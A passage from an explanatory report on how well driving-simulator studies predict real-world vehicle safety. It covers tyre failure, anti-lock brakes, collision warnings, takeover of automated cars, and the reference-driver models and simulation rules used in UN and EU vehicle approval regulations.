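| Lost control, unexpected failure | 17% | 50% | 97% |
| Lost control, expected failure | 3% | 19% | 39% |

Across the three versions, 55 percent of drivers lost control when the failure came as a surprise and 20 percent when they expected it. None of the surprised drivers braked first, and two thirds steered first. Of the drivers who expected the failure, 58 percent braked first, and 94 percent of those came to a controlled stop. The specific instructions made no difference.

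The steering-wheel angles in the table come from a computer calculation with no human driver. They rank the three versions in the same order as the experiment did, so the equations for the vehicle and the tyre were enough to produce the ranking. The experiment added data on how soon and how far people turn the wheel when startled.

The result therefore depends heavily on the tyre equations, which were a weak point. Ranney and colleagues based the damaged tyre partly on published data, not on measurements from a tyre-testing machine, and modelled a worst case in which the steel cords are exposed all the way round. They still concluded that the effect of understeer generalises to real driving.

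Rucoba, Liebbe and colleagues (2013), in *The Effectiveness of the National Advanced Driving Simulator (NADS)*, compared the simulator study with real crashes and with track tests in which a tyre lost its tread, and found inconsistent results. They suspect that the simulator reproduced the forces and noise of the failing tyre poorly, which may have made drivers react unusually, and that it simulated the damaged tyre's remaining grip inaccurately.

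Their real-world evidence is also biased. Test drivers on a track usually know that the tyre will fail, and in the simulator that knowledge alone cut losses of control by almost two thirds. Real cases are biased the other way, because a driver who stops safely after losing a tread may never report it. The disagreement therefore does not prove that the simulator exaggerated the danger. But the doubts about the tyre undermine the comparison between the three versions, the study's main purpose, because a vehicle model that is reliable with four good tyres can still be wrong when one has failed.

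### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) briefly release a wheel when it is about to lock, then brake it again, many times a second, so the driver can brake as hard as possible and still steer. In track tests by expert drivers, ABS kept cars stable and shortened stops on many surfaces. The first crash records, which became available in the early 1990s, showed 28 percent more fatal run-off-road crashes in cars with ABS.

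One theory was that ABS let frightened drivers steer off the road. Without ABS, hard braking locks the front wheels, and the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers. McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000) tested this theory in an older Iowa simulator, in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*. After about ten minutes of driving, 120 people each approached a junction where a car pulled out from the right and blocked half of their lane. The car started to move when the driver was 2.5 or 3 seconds away.

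| | ABS (80 drivers) | Ordinary brakes (40 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the other car | 31% | 43% |
| Left the road completely | 5% | 10% |
| Average steering input to avoid the car | 125° | 192° |

The results did not support the theory. All 120 drivers braked and steered, but those with ABS turned the wheel less and left the road less often. Eight departures are too few for a firm comparison, however. Another suspected cause was that drivers lift their foot when the ABS makes the pedal vibrate, but nobody did.

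The evidence that ABS prevented collisions is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The difference in collisions was not significant in the planned analysis, and became significant (p = 0.03) only when McGehee and colleagues accounted for each driver's exact speed. A simple comparison of the two groups gives a confidence interval from 30 percentage points fewer collisions with ABS to 7 points more. The half-second difference in timing mattered far more than ABS, since 60 percent of drivers crashed when they had 2.5 seconds and 10 percent when they had 3.

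Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, staged the same event on a test track with real cars and a foam obstacle. On wet pavement, ABS reduced crashes significantly. The simulator and track results therefore broadly agreed that ABS helped.

The long-term crash record is much less favourable. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) analysed American crashes from 1995 to 2007. The table gives its estimates for passenger cars. The ESC figures come from an earlier evaluation and show the effect of adding ESC to a car that already has ABS.

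| Type of crash | Change with ABS | Further change with ESC | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fatal | −1% | −14% | −15% |
| Fatal, run off the road | +9% | −36% | −30% |
| All police-reported | −6% | −8% | −14% |
| Collision with another vehicle, driver at fault | −17% | −13% | −28% |

ABS reduced collisions with other vehicles, the kind of crash the experiments had staged. On wet, snowy or icy roads, at-fault collisions fell by 37 percent. But fatal run-off-road crashes rose, by 34 percent on the same slippery roads, and this cancelled out the lives saved. The experiments had not reproduced the usual causes of run-off-road crashes. McGehee and colleagues point out that many happen when a driver takes a bend badly, is drowsy or has been drinking.

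### How drivers adapt to a safer car

Adaptation may also explain the disappointing record. Drivers who know that their car stops better may drive faster or follow more closely and lose the benefit. A driver whose car stops in 10 percent less distance loses the whole gain by driving about 5 percent faster.

As with phone calls, crash risk here depends on both exposure (how often drivers get into dangerous situations) and response (how well they handle them). In the junction experiment, drivers with ABS were about 0.74 times as likely to crash as those without it. But if they got into such situations 36 percent more often, the number of crashes would stay the same. A ten-minute drive with one staged hazard is too short to reveal such a change in habits.

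The strongest evidence for adaptation comes from a study of Munich taxi drivers, which McGehee and colleagues describe. The company assigned drivers at random to taxis with or without ABS. Passengers who did not know which taxis had ABS secretly rated the driving and judged the drivers with ABS significantly less cautious. Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis makes the stronger claim that people seek a constant level of risk, so no technical improvement can reduce crashes unless it also changes how much risk people accept. A review by McKenna found little support for this claim.

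Other evidence points against adaptation. NHTSA measured the speeds of passing cars from the roadside and found that cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting in ordinary driving. Speeds alone cannot establish this, since drivers could also adapt by following more closely or by going out in snow when they would otherwise have stayed home.

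The pattern of crashes does not show whether drivers adapted to ABS by taking more risks. If they had simply become more reckless, collisions with other vehicles should have increased too, but they fell. Moderate adaptation could still produce this pattern, because extra speed does the most harm in a wet bend, where ABS does little to help unless the driver is braking.

Drivers' lack of knowledge probably also played a part. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes shrank from 28 to 9 percent after 1995, when safety organisations began teaching drivers to keep their foot on the brake. Kahane and Dang found similar increases in older and newer cars, which suggests that better hardware did not cause the improvement. They still call the remaining increase unexplained.

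### When to warn of a collision

A forward collision warning works only if the driver responds to it. It has to come early enough for the driver to act, but if it comes before the driver sees any reason to brake, it becomes a nuisance. Engineers therefore need to know when drivers would start to brake without a warning.

An industry partnership called CAMP had measured on test tracks how late drivers can react to a car ahead and still avoid a crash. Drivers approached a mock-up of the back of a car, towed on a trailer that could absorb an impact of up to 16 km/h. The researchers asked them to wait until the last second at which they could still avoid it by braking normally, by braking hard or, in other runs, by changing lanes. NHTSA's *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project Task 4 Final Report* describes a repetition on the National Advanced Driving Simulator with 72 drivers and more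 than 4,000 runs.

In both places, a model based on the inverse of the time to collision predicted when drivers braked. There is a visual reason why this quantity should work. For a car of width *w* at distance *d* and a closing speed *v*, dividing the growth of the car's visual angle by the angle itself gives

(wv/d²) / (w/d) = v/d = 1 / time to collision

The width cancels out, so a driver can sense urgency from how quickly the image of the car ahead grows, without knowing the car's distance or size.

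The simulator and the track agreed best when the image of the car ahead grew quickly, as when that car braked hard or was standing still. Agreement was also better when drivers braked hard than when they braked normally, and much better for braking than for changing lanes. Where the results differed, drivers usually acted earlier in the simulator. NHTSA attributes the pattern to a weakness in the simulator's picture. That explanation is consistent with the difficulty that coarse displays cause when a gap closes slowly.

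Suppose, as an invented example, that drivers approach a stationary car at 72 km/h. In the simulator they start to brake when stopping requires a deceleration of 0.25 g, which is 82 metres from the car. On the track they start at 0.30 g, which is 68 metres away. An alarm set from the simulator data would sound 14 metres early, when many drivers in real cars would not yet see a need to brake.

Drivers in the simulator also kept a larger safety margin throughout the manoeuvre, and their peak braking and swerving were gentler. NHTSA therefore advises against using the number of collisions in the simulator as a measure. That advice applies to the ABS experiment, where collisions were the main outcome. The difference between the two groups' collision rates is safer to use than either rate alone, because both groups saw the same picture. But if that picture makes everyone cautious, there are fewer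 crashes for ABS to prevent.

This comparison tests the data engineers use to time a warning. It does not show that a warning works, because the drivers received none and knew they were about to brake late. In the test Ljung Aust described, the warning helped drivers only after they had met the emergency once. Neither experiment used ordinary traffic, where a driver may hear many false alarms before the first useful warning.

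### Taking back control from the car

In some cars, the driver may look away from the road while the car drives itself, but has to take over when the system signals. How long drivers need to take over has become a standard subject of simulator research, because it determines how early the system must alert them. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues summarise the evidence, most of it from simulators, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*

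A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and others found that drivers take over from automated driving sooner when the situation is urgent, when they are not holding a device, and when the takeover request combines a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Such comparisons need only relative validity, so designers can use them even if every response time in the simulator is off by a second.

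Simulators do seem to overstate response times. Eriksson and others reported in 2017 that drivers responded faster on the road. People may stay more alert in a moving car than in a simulator. Urgency probably doesn't explain the difference, because researchers cannot stage a near-crash on a public road. Requests there are usually less urgent, which should make responses slower according to the meta-analysis.

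If so, a system that gives drivers as much time as they need in a simulator will err on the safe side for the average person. But the first response is only part of taking over. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to watch the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 400 metres in that time. A driver can have both hands on the wheel well before then and still miss a hazard.

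The experiment by Bazilinskyy and colleagues shows that people can behave differently in real traffic. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a Renault, facing a dummy steering wheel and a live picture of the road, while a hidden driver controlled the car in Dutch traffic jams. The assessors received 88 requests to take back control, but they also took it back 43 times without a request, often to keep traffic flowing or because they saw a conflict developing. Most simulator experiments measure how long people take to respond to an alarm, which leaves out people who act before it.

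The eight assessors were experts whose job is to notice hazards, and they pressed buttons instead of steering, so their response times would be a poor guide to how quickly ordinary drivers respond. They had also been told to think aloud, which may have kept them attentive.

Drivers may become faster or slower at taking over as they adapt to a system. In road studies with a hidden driver, people became faster over several rides. Owners who have travelled for months without a single takeover request might become slower, but an experiment of an hour or two cannot show whether they do.

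### When simulator verdicts have held

Simulator results have held up best on real roads for systems that work without the driver's cooperation. ESC requires no new skill, and drivers have little to adapt to because most never notice it. ABS works only if the driver keeps pressing the brake pedal, and a warning or a takeover request works only if the driver responds. For these systems, whether the results hold also depends on how people drive after months of ownership.

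The simulated vehicle must also be accurate in the part that determines the outcome. Papelis and colleagues built the two ESC systems into vehicle equations they had calibrated. The tread study, however, depended on a damaged tyre that nobody had measured on a machine, although technicians could have tested such a tyre before the first participant arrived.

It is safest for researchers to apply a result only to the type of crash they staged. The ABS experiments staged a car pulling out at a junction, and on the road ABS reduced collisions between vehicles. It would have been a mistake to extend that result to all crashes, including those in which a single car runs off the road on a wet bend.

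Large effects are also more robust to simulator error than small ones. ESC cut losses of control to a sixth, so even a simulator that doubled the apparent benefit would have correctly shown that ESC helps. The 12-point difference for ABS left much less room for error.

The evidence for these conditions comes from a handful of systems, and researchers could identify the conditions only after seeing the crash records. The sample is also one-sided, because a system that looks useless in a simulator may never go on sale and would then leave no crash record. Nobody knows how many good systems developers have dropped because of misleading simulator results.

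## Simulator evidence and reference drivers in vehicle approval rules

Approval authorities have to decide on a system years before crash records can show whether it works, and simulation helps them do so. They accept some tests in which people drive a simulator, and they judge automated cars against a computer model of a human driver.

### A model driver for automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021) sets the rules for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on a motorway until they have to ask the driver to take over. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules like these. The original text limited the systems to 60 km/h, and a later amendment allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself.

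Under the regulation, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A car can pull in so close that braking could not prevent a crash, so authorities need a way to decide which crashes were preventable. In situations that the regulation does not specify, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

An annex to UNECE's current version turns this phrase into two computer models of a driver. They cover three situations: a car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. The authority can simulate a situation with one of the models driving. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system should avoid it too. Otherwise it counts as unpreventable, although the system may still avoid it. The annex presents the models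 as guidance, so an authority does not have to use them.

The simpler one, here called the delay model, waits a fixed time and then brakes hard. The regulation gives no reasons for its values, but the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) explains where they came from.

| Step in the delay model | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The other car leaves its normal wandering zone | 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | Observations of real traffic |
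| The driver judges the risk | 0.4 s | Driving simulator, 20 people |
| The driver starts to brake | 0.75 s | Practice of Japanese police and courts |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | Japanese braking tests |
| Full braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | The same tests, drivers with special training |
| Braking begins only below a certain time to collision | 2 s | UN guideline on collision warnings |

Only the 0.4-second risk perception time came from people in a driving simulator. Each of the 20 drivers had a car cut in front of them twice. They took about 0.8 seconds to perceive the risk the first time and 0.4 seconds the second time, when they were wary. The association used the second figure, reasoning that the first also included the time needed to recognise the lane change, which the model handles separately through the wandering zone.

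The reasoning is defensible but leaves out surprise. The drop of 0.4 seconds is about the same as the one Engström and colleagues found when drivers met the same emergency a second time. The association also uses the 0.4 seconds for the other two situations, which the experiment did not include.

### What a tenth of a second is worth

Suppose a car cuts in and holds a constant speed 10 m/s (36 km/h) below that of the car behind. The gap that the delay model needs has three parts:

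reaction: 10 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 11.5 m
braking builds up, closing speed falls to 7.7 m/s: 5.5 m
full braking: 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) = 3.9 m

The total distance is about 21 metres, measured from the moment the other car leaves its wandering zone. If the gap is larger than that, the crash counts as preventable. Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 1 metre.

If the association had used the drivers' first reaction, 0.8 seconds, the model would need a gap of 25 metres. An automated system would then be excused for crashes with gaps between 21 and 25 metres, so the shorter time the association chose makes the rule stricter. The choice of trained drivers for the braking value matters much less, because using the 0.689 g that ordinary drivers reached in the same tests would add less than 1 metre.

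The model driver matters most for sudden manoeuvres. The original regulation's separate formula for cars that cut in applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. A car 1.8 metres wide that moves steadily from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane reaches that point after travelling 1.15 metres sideways. If its sideways speed is more than about 1.6 m/s, the formula does not apply, and the competent and careful driver becomes the standard.

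### The model drivers in 38 real near-crashes

A benchmark model of human driving should at least avoid the crashes that people avoid. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested this in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, using 38 near-crashes from the SHRP 2 naturalistic driving study in which a slower car cut in. They reconstructed both cars' movements, mainly from video. Then they removed the real driver's reaction by holding that driver's car at a constant speed from the moment it began to slow down, and let each model driver take over.

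| | Real drivers | Delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a braking response | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking | – | 0.5 s later than the driver | 0.7 s earlier than the driver |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The delay model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events. In three of the four events without a response, the time to collision was above 2 seconds when the model was ready to brake, and it kept rising because the other car sped up. None of the four ended in a crash. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have been crashes, and the delay model failed to prevent three of those 24.

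All three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The model always responds 1.15 seconds after that car leaves the wandering zone, however urgent the situation is. Markkula and colleagues found that real drivers in rear-end emergencies react sooner when the danger grows faster. The model is therefore weakest in sudden cut-ins, where the original regulation relies on it most.

The model's three crashes are too few to give a precise rate, and the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 21 percent of such events. Leaving out real crashes has little effect on the comparison, because only three of the 685 cut-in events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. Excluding drivers whose distraction contributed to the event could favor the real drivers more, though a competent and careful driver should not be distracted either.

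The half-second delay is less certain than the crashes. Olleja and colleagues took the real driver's reaction to begin when the car slowed at 0.2 m/s², which can happen when the driver only lifts off the accelerator. The model goes straight to hard braking, so part of the delay could be the time real drivers spent coasting before they braked.

The study also does not show that the simulator experiment produced a wrong number, because it tests the whole model, and the simulator supplied only 0.4 of the 1.15 seconds of delay. Using the longer reaction time from the drivers' first cut-in would have made the model respond even later. The fixed delay and the wandering zone are more likely causes of the late response, and neither depends on simulator quality.

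### A model that brakes too early

The regulation's other model anticipates. It comes from the European Commission's research centre and uses fuzzy logic, which grades a danger from 0 to 1 instead of treating it as present or absent. It begins by checking whether the other car could arrive in the lane before the automated car has passed it:

d_side / v_side < (d_ahead + L₁ + L₂) / Δv + 0.1

where d_side is the sideways distance between the cars, v_side the other car's sideways speed, d_ahead the gap, L₁ and L₂ the lengths of the two cars and Δv the closing speed. If the condition holds, the model calculates whether the gap is safe, and brakes gently or hard depending on how far it falls short.

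An example shows why this leads to early braking. An automated car travels at 108 km/h (30 m/s). A car 50 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 72 km/h and drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s, which may be ordinary weaving. The cars are 1.7 metres apart sideways, and each is 4.5 metres long. The left side of the formula is 5.7 seconds and the right side is 6.0, so the condition holds. The model then treats the gap as far too short for a car that might brake hard, and slows down at 4 m/s², the strongest braking it classes as comfortable. The delay model would not brake yet, because the time to collision is 5 seconds.

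In the near-crashes, the fuzzy model reacted earlier than the driver in 28 of 38 events, and by more than 2 seconds in five of those. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Mattas, Albano and colleagues had already run both models on ordinary motorway traffic in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), and the fuzzy model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

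A reference driver model that brakes too late classes as unpreventable some crashes that people do avoid, so an unsafe system could pass. A model that brakes at the first sideways twitch may avoid crashes that no careful person could, which makes the standard stricter than intended. A car built to match this second model would often brake for no visible reason, which annoys passengers and can surprise the driver behind. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and validating any new model on crashes as well as near-crashes.

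### Where people still have to take part

Simulation plays a different role in each of the main sets of rules:

| Rules | Who or what is tested | Use of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU, drowsiness warnings | System with at least 10 human drivers | Driving simulator allowed |
| EU, distraction warnings | System with a test driver in the real car | Speed and surroundings may be simulated |
| UN Regulation 157, lane keeping | Automated system | Software adds to physical tests |
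| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | Assistance system | Software, if shown to be credible |
| Global rules of 2026, automated driving | Automated system | Software, alongside track and road tests |
| Euro NCAP ratings | Car and crash-test dummy | Software, checked against physical tests |

Only the EU rules on drowsiness warnings give the driving simulator a central place. According to the Council of the European Union (2021), these warnings have been compulsory for new types of vehicle since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024, except vehicles that cannot exceed 70 km/h. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets out the test procedure. The manufacturer must test the system with people or recordings of people, and cannot substitute a programmable machine for the driver.

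The drowsiness warning system must warn the driver at level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale at the latest, and may do so at level 7. In tests on real roads, a backup such as a second driver with a second set of pedals has to be ready to intervene. Simulator tests do not need this backup, but the manufacturer has to document the simulator's limitations. This includes comparing the system's main input data, such as steering or lane position, with data from the vehicle in real conditions.

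This is a sensible demand, but a comparison with alert drivers would not be enough, because in the experiment by Koopmans and colleagues sleep loss increased weaving much less on the road than in the simulator. If a manufacturer scaled a simulator alarm threshold of 35 centimetres by the ratio between rested drivers' weaving in the two places, the road threshold would be 24.8 centimetres. The sleepless men's weaving on the road averaged slightly less than that, so the alarm would miss more than half of them if their values were spread evenly around the average. The manufacturer therefore needs road data from sleepy drivers too, which the regulation does not expressly require.

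The minimum sample is also small, at 10 people who must each produce at least one correct warning or one missed case of drowsiness. If the system warned 7 of 10 people who had one drowsy spell each, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. False alarms do not count towards the minimum, although they affect whether drivers leave the system switched on.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) bases distraction warnings on simple limits for where and how long the driver looks. Its annexes require a warning when a driver looks at the lower part of the cabin, roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h. At 49 km/h, a car travels 82 metres in 6 seconds.

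For spot checks by the authorities, at least one test driver sits in the real vehicle and looks at set points, such as a knee, the glove box or the central screen. Conditions and speed may be simulated, so the car can stand still. By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat or beard. A parked car is adequate for testing whether the camera and software can measure gaze direction. The test provides little evidence about natural distraction, and a driver absorbed in a phone call who keeps looking at the road would not exceed the limits.

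### Showing that a virtual test is credible

In approval rules for automated driving, "simulation" mostly means software with no person involved. Under Regulation 157, manufacturers may use it for situations that are hard to stage on a track. They must show what the tool covers, that it is valid for the situation in question and that its results correlate with physical tests. The authority may compare the tool's results with those from its own track or road tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests the regulation requires.

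Correlation is a weak standard on its own. Suppose the car always stops 1 metre farther from the obstacle in software than it does on the track. The results would correlate perfectly, but a car that stops 50 centimetres short of the obstacle in software would hit it in reality. Software results therefore also need absolute validity if they are judged against a pass mark.

UNECE Regulation 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, and one of its annexes covers the credibility of virtual tools. UN guidelines on automated driving break credibility down into what a tool can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. They also list driving simulators with a person at the controls among the virtual methods, mainly for studying how people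 and automation interact.

The newest rules cover cars that can do all of the driving. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and a parallel global technical regulation. The proposal for the global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after the cars go on sale (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). A separate proposal would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations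 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

Euro NCAP is a consumer programme that awards stars to new cars and does not decide whether a car may be sold. Since 2024, its ratings have included simulated side impacts with an occupant on the far side of the car. The manufacturer runs these simulations without a human driver, using computer models of the car and the dummy that are checked against physical tests.

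Virtual tests of automated driving could also lead to consumer ratings. Zenzic (2022), an organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles, compared virtual and physical tests of lane keeping systems in a British project to develop a trial rating scheme. The project chose two situations that both Regulation 157 and Euro NCAP already used, a car cutting in and a car swerving away from an obstacle. It treated physical tests as necessary for consumers to trust the virtual ones.
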